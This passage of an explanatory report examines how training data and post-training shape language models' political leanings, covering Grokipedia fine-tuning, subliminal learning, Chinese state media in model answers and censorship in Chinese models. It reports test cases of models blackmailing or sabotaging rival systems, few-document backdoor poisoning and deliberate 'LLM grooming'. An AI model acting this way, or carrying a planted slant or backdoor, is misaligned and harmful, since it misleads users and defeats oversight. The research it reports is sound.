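The encyclopedia experiment comes closest to Musk's plan for Grok because some of its models were trained on text from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Elbouanani and colleagues found political articles and biographies of politicians that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They trained one copy of each model on Wikipedia's versions and another on Grokipedia's, with the same settings. The smaller model was trained on about 165 million tokens. Rewriting that much text would cost about $1,400 at Grok 4.5's launch prices, with a 500-token instruction for each article.

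Each copy then debated simulated users about the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. A user argued for one side over five turns, and other language models judged whether the copy accepted the argument. Left-wing and right-wing users each argued both sides. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. This let the researchers separate a model's response to left-wing or right-wing reasoning from its response to the conclusion.

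Before the extra training, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments 16.2 percentage points more often than right-wing users', after adjustment for other differences. The gap was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and -1.2 after training on Grokipedia, which is too close to zero to count as a preference for the right. For the larger model, the gap was 14.3 points before the extra training, 8.6 after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia.

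The Wikipedia copies make this convincing. The larger model's gap fell by 14.2 points after training on Grokipedia, but 40 percent of that drop also occurred after training on Wikipedia, so Grokipedia's particular content cannot explain all of it. Fine-tuning can change political scores in ways that have little to do with anyone's aims. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) used politically charged datasets and control datasets, and found that fine-tuning and prompt wording each significantly affected scores.

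The study measures how receptive a model is to users' arguments, though, not which opinions it expresses when nobody is arguing with it. A model could respond equally to arguments from both sides and still produce left-wing opinions unprompted. The articles also cover politics so broadly that the experiment cannot show whether the shift would extend to subjects they omit. The researchers used only one random seed, so their margins of error reflect differences between the 62 statements but not variation between training runs.

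### From one political issue to another

Zhang and colleagues tested that spread directly. Their dataset has about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. One question asks whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer says yes and points to systemic bias, while the right-leaning one says courts should judge each case individually.

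The team fine-tuned models on the right-leaning answers for a single topic, then asked them about other topics. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, training on crime moved answers on other topics by about 0.85 on the scale from -1 to 1, and training on gender moved them by about 0.5. The average across the six training topics was 0.63, equivalent to about 31 in every 100 answers switching from left to right.

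To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers compared the left-trained and right-trained copies and picked out the neurons (small units of the network) whose activity differed most. About 4 percent of neurons differed on all six topics. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right in general. Freezing them during fine-tuning reduced the spillover in the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.63 to 0.42, while answers on the trained topic still shifted. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spillover.

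So a model seems to learn something like a general left-right position along with its opinions on particular issues. This may be because people who write conservative articles about crime often write conservative articles about taxes too, and a model learns from both. Training it to sound conservative on crime may then push it towards writing like someone who is conservative on both.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The test prompt told models to write an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective", and the model that classified the answers could choose only left or right, so a faint lean counted as much as a strong one. The scores measure which way a model leans when told to lean, and it may answer an ordinary user quite differently.

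### Teaching reasons instead of answers

An owner could also train a model on general principles and hope that it applies them to politics by itself. Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that principles can carry over. Training on their documents and stories about Anthropic's constitution greatly reduced blackmail in a fictional scenario. They also compared several kinds of example conversation and found large differences.

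In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system had a chance to do something unethical to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a rival system, and didn't take it. This cut the model's rate of misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them, about 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1 percent.

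The team then tried conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these worked as well as training on the 85 million, although the conversations looked much less like the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

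Kutasov and colleagues did not test politics, so applying their findings to an imposed political slant is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Essays on why governments usually manage things badly might change a model's answers about railways or school meals even if they mention neither, whereas a set of approved answers about railways might change little else.

The later training that these effects survived also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction, but a political slant might have to survive later training that rewards balance. Some evidence suggests that it could, although this evidence is not about politics either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining documents that portrayed AI systems as misaligned made the model more misaligned, and the effect persisted through post-training.

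It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the document format. The animal-welfare researchers compared documents with question-and-answer pairs on similar subjects, but the model trained on documents saw 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other saw only 0.19 million. Having 27 times as much text would have given the documents an advantage whatever their format.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

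In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For instance, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to say cats.

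This may be an unreliable way to hide propaganda. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. In one test, a Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers. Under Qwen's usual prompt, it did so in 0.9 percent, compared with 8.9 percent before training.

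Nief and colleagues also found that the effect appeared only with LoRA and disappeared when they updated all the model's weights. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports instead that the transfer does not depend on LoRA. Its researchers gave the teacher its preference by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt, which made the transfer stronger and more reliable. But they too note that subliminal learning does not occur with every preference, model or training method.

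According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, but it can also occur between different models if the teacher's text covers enough subjects. A company that trains new models on text from its older ones, as xAI does with Grok, may therefore be more exposed to the effect than one that buys text from elsewhere.

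Most of this research concerns harmless tastes. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) included a political trait, admiration for Ronald Reagan, but that is much narrower than a political outlook. The claim that a slanted Grok could pass its politics to a successor through mathematics exercises is therefore an inference. An owner who wanted that result would have little reason to rely on this method, since training on political articles is more direct. The risk is greater for a developer who tries to remove a slant by deleting every political document an older model wrote, because the remaining text might still carry some of the slant.

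### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on other subjects. As Terry recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to misbehave in areas unrelated to programming. They also trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it started to act as if it were living in the 19th century. One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author would write such text and then imitates that author elsewhere.

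Terry tested whether something similar would happen with politics. Terry trained one copy of a model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both copies then rated their support for gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, the two main parties and other political subjects.

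The ratings changed, but not as expected. On most questions, the southern and coastal copies resembled each other more than they resembled the original model. The original was nearly certain to rate its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies occasionally gave it 1. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original chose 5. Both also rated their support for gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion rights, a liberal one, higher than the original did.

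Some of this was probably confusion. When Terry asked the southern copy to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, it sometimes defended the number, sometimes said it had meant 9, and once replied that marriage equality was a basic human right. The training may also have taught both copies to give opinions at all, since the original usually said that as an AI it had none. Either possibility would explain the similarity between the copies better than a hidden link between football and politics.

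An owner's training can have political effects that nobody intended. These effects also make imposed slants harder to detect. If a hundred answers about sport can change a model's answers about immigration, an odd political answer is weak evidence that somebody trained the model on immigration.

### When a slant would stay confined

Other evidence suggests that the effects of training often don't spread far enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which sets out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

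This can be reconciled with Kutasov and colleagues' results. They also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Even their more successful methods had gaps. A model that had learned the constitution from documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what "you" believe. It had learned facts about a character called Claude but did not fully apply them to itself.

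Together, the experiments suggest that an imposed view is less likely to affect a model's other opinions if it has few connections to them in ordinary text. Opinions on crime and the economy often go together, at least in American politics, so a slant on one is likely to affect the other. An opinion on whether Veldonia's last election was fair has no such connections, so a model trained to call that election orderly might well answer normally about elections in every other country.

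The form of the training text probably matters too. A single stock reply gives a model little to apply to other questions, whereas an argument that foreign observers are always biased could change its answers about many elections. The effect can also depend on the situation, as the student model's preference for wolves depended on the system prompt. A developer can also keep a slant narrow on purpose. Zhang and colleagues designed their neuron-freezing method to prevent unwanted side effects, but an owner could use it to slant one topic with less effect on others.

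None of the experiments tests all these conditions together, so they are reasonable guesses and not rules.

### How much text it takes

Some of the clearest evidence about how much text it takes to change a model's behavior comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into a training set to make a model misbehave. Security researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly the same, even though the largest dataset was over 40 times the size of the smallest.

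These attacks don't show that a few documents could also change a large model's politics, because they created backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the rest of the training set doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently, and adding more ordinary text barely weakens the backdoor.

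Text meant to teach a model a general outlook competes with far more training data than text meant to plant a backdoor. A slanted article about immigration, for example, may be one of millions of documents on the subject, written from many points of view. The model also has to apply the outlook to questions phrased in countless ways, while a backdoor only needs to link one signal to one response.

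Some political claims fall between these extremes. If only 2,000 other documents mention Veldonia's election, the ministry's 100,000 articles would outnumber them 50 to one. The same number of articles about immigration would be a tiny fraction of the text on that subject. The amount of other text on the same subject may therefore matter more than the size of the whole corpus, although Souly and colleagues did not test political claims. Elbouanani and colleagues changed a model's politics, but they trained on all their articles at once, so their main results do not show whether a tenth as many would have been enough.

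### From laboratory copies to commercial models

The political experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and trained them on concentrated political text at the end of their training. In a real pretraining corpus, the same text would be a much smaller share of the data. The 165 million tokens of encyclopedia articles would make up less than 0.002 percent of the 10 trillion or more tokens on which xAI trained Grok 4.5. The articles would also appear alongside documents with opposing views, since the open datasets that Ceron and colleagues sampled all contained text from both left and right.

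Repeating the articles or saving them for midtraining would bring the conditions closer to those in the experiments, but the model would still go through post-training, which may change its political leanings again. Elbouanani and colleagues tested their models immediately after the political training.

Post-training can have a large effect on a model's political leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave questions from a large American election survey to three models before and after they learned to follow instructions. The models mostly came out near the political centre before this training, but all three were close to the typical answers of strong Democrats afterwards. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ceron and colleagues that models' positions matched their pretraining data in most cases before any post-training. The tests may explain the difference,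 because a model that cannot yet follow instructions may answer a survey erratically, and erratic answers could average out near the centre even if the model has learned a leaning.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers some evidence that post-training can hide a political leaning without removing it. The researchers pushed a model's internal activity in partisan directions while it wrote. The text followed the push in the version without post-training but stayed balanced in the post-trained version. The title slightly overstates the results, because the internal partisan score would have moved equally in both versions whatever they wrote. Still, if post-training can block a leaning this way, an owner who rewrote only the pretraining text might not see the intended leaning in the finished chatbot's answers.

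There is evidence from commercial models for training on values. Anthropic has applied the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, although the researchers say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models grow. An owner trying to impose a political slant could likewise combine pretraining documents, example conversations and rewards. The political experiments changed one of these at a time, so they may underestimate what a determined company could do. They also used concentrated training, which may overestimate the effect of a rewritten encyclopedia by itself.

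## Chinese state media traced from the web into model answers

Experiments that train a model on chosen political text cannot show how much of that text reaches commercial models on its own. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to trace the Chinese government's writing from the web into chatbots' answers. They ran six linked studies and accept that none of them is conclusive alone.

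The researchers traced what they call state-coordinated media, which is news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. Their collection includes 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. An earlier project had picked these from about 10 million articles because their wording appeared to come from scripts by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The rest of the collection is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". The app's purpose is obvious, but many of the scripted articles ran in commercial newspapers, where they could easily pass for ordinary reporting, both to readers and in data collected by web crawlers.

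### State wording in an open corpus

The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Its makers built it from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 189 million documents.

To find copied passages, the researchers broke each document into sequences of five consecutive words and scored pairs of documents by how many sequences they shared. If a web page and a news article each contained 500 different sequences, they would need to share 100 of them to reach the cutoff score of 0.2. Two assistants read a sample of pairs to check the method. Among pairs that scored just above the cutoff, one assistant judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

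Over 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The text about Chinese politics in a model's training data from this corpus therefore contains far more state wording than the overall figure suggests.

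These percentages count documents that contain some state wording, so the state's share of the text is smaller. Most matched pages shared only some passages with an official article, and many were a jumble of unrelated items. But the method misses paraphrases and most other state media, and it cannot detect what censors kept out of the corpus.

Waight and colleagues say in a summary for general readers that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison understates how common Wikipedia text is, because it counts state wording on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

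Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a website the researchers could identify as belonging to the Chinese government or a Chinese news outlet. Their list of such sites was probably incomplete, but most of the wording seems to have spread through reposts and through other writers' use of standard official phrases. A developer who blocked every listed site would still collect most of the matched documents.

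### Finishing the government's sentences

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue. They counted the model's ending as memorised if changing less than 40 percent of its characters would turn it into the real one.

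GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases. Language models can repeat very little of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 percent for GPT-J, a smaller open model. The five models completed state phrases at least as often as general phrases. With a cutoff twice as strict, the rates for state phrases fell by about half.

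Memorization explains a model's ability to complete official slogans better than guessing does. Political language is formulaic, so a model might guess the end of a slogan it had never read. To check, the researchers looked at how each opening continued in about 9.5 million web documents. Only 6 percent of the state openings always ended the same way, compared with 44 percent of the general ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

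The test cannot show where a model learned a phrase, and the source could have been a foreign newspaper quoting Chinese officials. A model that finishes a slogan also will not necessarily defend the policy behind it.

### What scripted news does to a model

For the third study, the researchers used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, because it had seen so little Chinese that state media could hardly have influenced it already. They trained separate copies on each of three kinds of Chinese text, then taught every copy to answer questions using the same mostly English examples. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received no extra Chinese text.

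| Extra training text | How the researchers chose it | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, the central government holds power |
| Scripted news | Articles that followed a government script | No, it is a democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted articles of similar topic, year and length | No, it has a hybrid system |
| General web text | CulturaX pages of similar length with little or no state wording | Yes, under the Communist Party |

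After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used at most 3.3 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what Elbouanani and colleagues used in their encyclopedia experiment.

Training on general Chinese web text also made the answers somewhat more favourable, so part of the change comes simply from training on Chinese. But scripted news had a larger effect, which training on Chinese alone cannot explain.

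The unscripted news was used to test whether Chinese newspapers' political coverage has the same effect without the scripts. The unscripted articles also had a smaller effect than the scripted ones. The two sets were matched only loosely, on topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events. But the government also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles, so the gap measures what scripting adds to an already controlled press and probably understates the effect of media control as a whole.

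The 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. Single examples are also a poor guide. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the copy trained on general web text answered yes and described a multi-party system. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered yes, but added that candidates needed government approval.

Waight and colleagues caution that they added the scripted news near the end of their model's training, when new text has the most influence. The effect shrank when they used Chinese examples to teach the model to answer questions, which suggests that ordinary post-training can offset some of it. They repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and reached the same conclusions.

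### Asking in Chinese and in English

Scripted news had the strongest effect when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. The effect was weaker in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker still in most other languages. If state media has also influenced commercial models, those models' answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The researchers translated the answers so that both were in the same language and the assistants could not tell which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

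The researchers then tested more models on 828 questions about six countries, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese-language version was more favourable in 68.8 percent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Of each company's two models, the larger had the higher percentage.

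The fifth study used real questions, since those written by researchers can be artificial. It took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap appeared again in all four models. The WildChat conversations also show how such answers might spread. The researchers examined 98 prompts about Chinese politics. In 46 of them, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and in 29 they asked for information or an opinion.

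Two findings count against the idea that the gap exists only because people writing in Chinese think better of China. In the third study, scripted news changed answers more than general Chinese text did. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which patriotism among Chinese writers would not easily explain.

Post-training is another possible cause, because developers may teach a model to be cautious about certain governments. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent about five freer ones. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused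 to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal laws, including those against insulting the monarch. A model can therefore favour a government because it has learned about that government's laws, even if it has not adopted the government's opinions.

### The same pattern in 37 countries

If controlled media influence models, the pattern should also appear outside China. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, so most text in that language probably comes from one media system. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and politics, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

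Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, answers were similar in both languages or slightly harsher in the national language. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing news outlets have a commercial reason to publish negative stories.

The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China instead of the speakers' own country, which is evidence against poor translation or a general tendency to be polite in some languages as the explanation. The original result held with other measures of media freedom, and with Spanish or Chinese in place of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

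The researchers call this result correlational, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much people publish online. But the researchers predicted the result from the Chinese case, which makes it stronger evidence.

### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the models it tested were obsolete by then. The researchers therefore repeated several of the studies on models current in spring 2026. Messing, one of the team, reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

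The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Messing expected this because larger models memorise more, but the test was also easier. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and counted a match anywhere in the reply. They applied the looser matching rule to the old models' replies too, but did not give those models the new instruction or the extra space. The comparison between state phrases and general ones is safer because each model faced both under the same conditions. Completion rates for state phrases were still at least as high as those for general ones.

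Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English can miss a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer about China was more favourable in Chinese only 59 percent of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. They called the political system a "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and the legal system "fundamentally fair and just".

*Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compared models with each other in the same language, using the Bradley-Terry method, which turns the results of many paired comparisons into a single scale, as chess ratings do. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 of giving a more favourable answer than an average competitor. The ranking leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the questions in the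 main audit, so the ranking does not fully show how it handles sensitive subjects.

### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past. Officials scripted the newspaper articles between 2012 and 2022, and ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022, so the officials were almost certainly writing for newspaper readers. The models picked up the slant in training.

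If a Chinese company's model praises the Communist Party in Chinese, that alone is weak evidence that the company slanted it, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also became more favourable in Chinese. An accuser would need to show a larger slant than models pick up from the web. DeepSeek's models do show a larger slant. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, R1 was more favourable to China on 99 percent of questions, in English as well as Chinese. But this does not show that anyone wrote text to produce the extra slant, which could also come from a larger share of Chinese text, from filtering under China's rules or from post-training.

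The studies also show how a government could use this route on purpose. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a great deal on a subject, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and little used outside the country. Veldonia's ministry would be much better placed if Veldonians had their own language than if it had to compete with the world's English-language press. In a smaller study of countries' vaccination schedules, the researchers also found signs that public health messages influence models in a similar way.

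State media are also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. A government can therefore gain influence over models without publishing more. It can also supply text directly, as China does through its state-backed corpus.

### Websites that may be written for models

The best-known suspected attempt to influence model answers deliberately through web content is Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open-weight model for European languages, summarises the investigations. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a coordinated group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in several European languages. Investigators later found that the group, also known as the Pravda network, had published over 3.6 million articles in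 2024. They concluded that it apparently aimed mainly to fill models' training data rather than to reach human readers, and they named this tactic "LLM grooming".

If the investigators are right, these articles were written as training data for models whose developers never asked for them. But the investigators inferred this aim from the network's behavior, and *TildeOpen LLM* cites no order or memo that states it. Sites like these could also be meant to rank higher in search results or to make a story look widely reported.

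There is less evidence that the network has changed any model. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers, but a chatbot that found a Pravda page through a web search could repeat the story without having trained on it.

The network published more articles in one year than the 3.1 million documents with Chinese state wording in CulturaX, a volume large enough to take seriously. But many of the articles may never reach a training set, because developers delete duplicates and filter out low-quality pages. The articles are also spread over dozens of languages, and would matter most in those with little other text.

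Developers can block the Pravda network's own sites fairly easily. TildeOpen's team removed web domains that the European Union has sanctioned, including the network's, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. The team believed it was the first to filter Russian state propaganda out of a language model's training data in this way. Blocking domains would be much less effective once other sites had copied the articles, as has happened with Chinese scripted news.

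## Whether censored Chinese models lack facts or withhold them

State media shape a model by adding official text to its training data. Censorship can remove text before pretraining, so the model never learns the facts, or it can happen in post-training, which teaches the model to withhold facts it has learned.

If a Veldonian developer deleted the observers' reports before pretraining, nobody could get the facts about the ballot stuffing out of the model. If the developer kept the reports but trained the model to refuse questions about the election, someone who downloaded the model might be able to extract them. Only the deletion would change what the model learned about the election, so telling the two cases apart helps show how far censorship has reached into the training data.

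### How often Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The others were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, incidents in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

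When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which missed the key components of the right answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models and about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM. BaiChuan's figure probably understates its inaccuracy, because it refuses most questions and so has fewer chances to get them wrong.

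Some wrong answers look like trained evasion, such as one Chinese model's reply that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That error looks more like a lack of facts, because models often invent details about people who rarely appear in their training data. Pan and Xu accept that both content blocking and sparse training data can produce such errors.

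### Does the language gap rule out censored text?

Pan and Xu suspect that companies deliberately restrict their models' answers. The main alternative is that the models inherited the restrictions from censored Chinese text. If so, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

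This is reasonable evidence that inherited censorship is not the whole explanation, since the scripted news that Waight and colleagues tested also had its strongest effect in Chinese. But the comparison does not show whether a model lacks facts or withholds them. If a developer filtered both the Chinese and the English parts of its corpus, the language gap would also be small, and the model would lack the facts in both languages.

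The language gap can also come from post-training, because a developer can teach a model to refuse in one language and not in another. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to using the gap as a test. In its data, the gap between languages was about as large as the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so Pan and Xu's comparison would have given a different result there.

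Censored text has some effect on models. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, built a classifier that told censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91 percent accuracy. Using it to test popular models, they found signs of censorship bias in all of them. Because this bias appeared in every model tested, it doesn't explain a large gap between Chinese and foreign models well, unless the Chinese models learned from much more censored text.

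The refusals are better evidence of deliberate restriction than the language comparison. A model trained on little text about a protest will usually guess or answer vaguely, whereas a stock apology normally appears because developers trained the model to give it or a filter inserted it. This evidence is imperfect because Pan and Xu detected refusals partly by searching short replies for phrases such as "I don't know", which could sometimes be true.

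Pan and Xu also picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so they were not simply cautious or incapable. Gaps in the training data could still explain the other refusals. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them, so Chinese training data probably covers them better than the more sensitive subjects.

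ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four models and was the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 rules on generative AI. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain its low rate too, and the two explanations can't be separated with only one such model.

Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current Chinese models.

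### From refusal to official answers

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports tests from early 2025 in which researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 rarely refused outright, with only 12 topics (1.9 percent) producing an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases (11.1 percent), its written reasoning contained keywords from the question but its answer contained none of them. None of the 20 control topics produced either result.

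These omissions suggest that R1 avoids some subjects, but they are little evidence of what it knows. Its reasoning may name a protest only because the question did.

One result in the study hints that R1 lacks some facts. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and used V3's reply as an estimate of the answer R1 should have given. On historical topics, V3's reply was always fairly similar to R1's actual answer, even though R1 had suppressed about a quarter of those topics. R1's reasoning may therefore have strayed from the subject along with its answer, which the researchers attribute to filtering in V3, biased training data or both. But the study included only 19 historical topics, so this evidence comes from about five suppressed ones.

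Newer models refuse less and repeat the official account more. Yang and colleagues collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models that accept images and text, seven of them Chinese. Two other AI models separately judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the Chinese government's version of events. One answer described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre.

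Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers with official framing rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, then 21.4, then 33.0. Refusals fell from 9.0 percent to 2.0 in the third generation, then rose to 4.6 in the fourth. The models also differed in size and design, so changes in political training may not explain the whole trend. The measured rates are probably too low, since each judge found fewer than half of the cases that most human raters identified.

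Qwen's text models follow a similar pattern. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models from three generations 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5 refused one and Qwen3 refused four, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none. An AI judge scored the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda), and the average rose with each generation, from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5. Frank warns that such judges tend to see evasion where human raters see an incomplete answer, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The limit on refusals in China's 2025 standard may have encouraged this change.

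Users can see from a refusal that something is missing, but they cannot tell from a fluent official answer whether the model has also learned a different account or was trained only on the official one. Omitted facts are not a reliable sign of censorship either. In the image study, foreign models failed to give a complete and correct account even more often than Chinese ones, mostly because they omitted facts. A model may describe a photograph blandly because it does not recognise the people in it.

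*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese ones were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. If a model will help organise a rally in an invented country, its refusal to help with one in China is probably not due to ignorance.

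### Facts that models know but usually leave out

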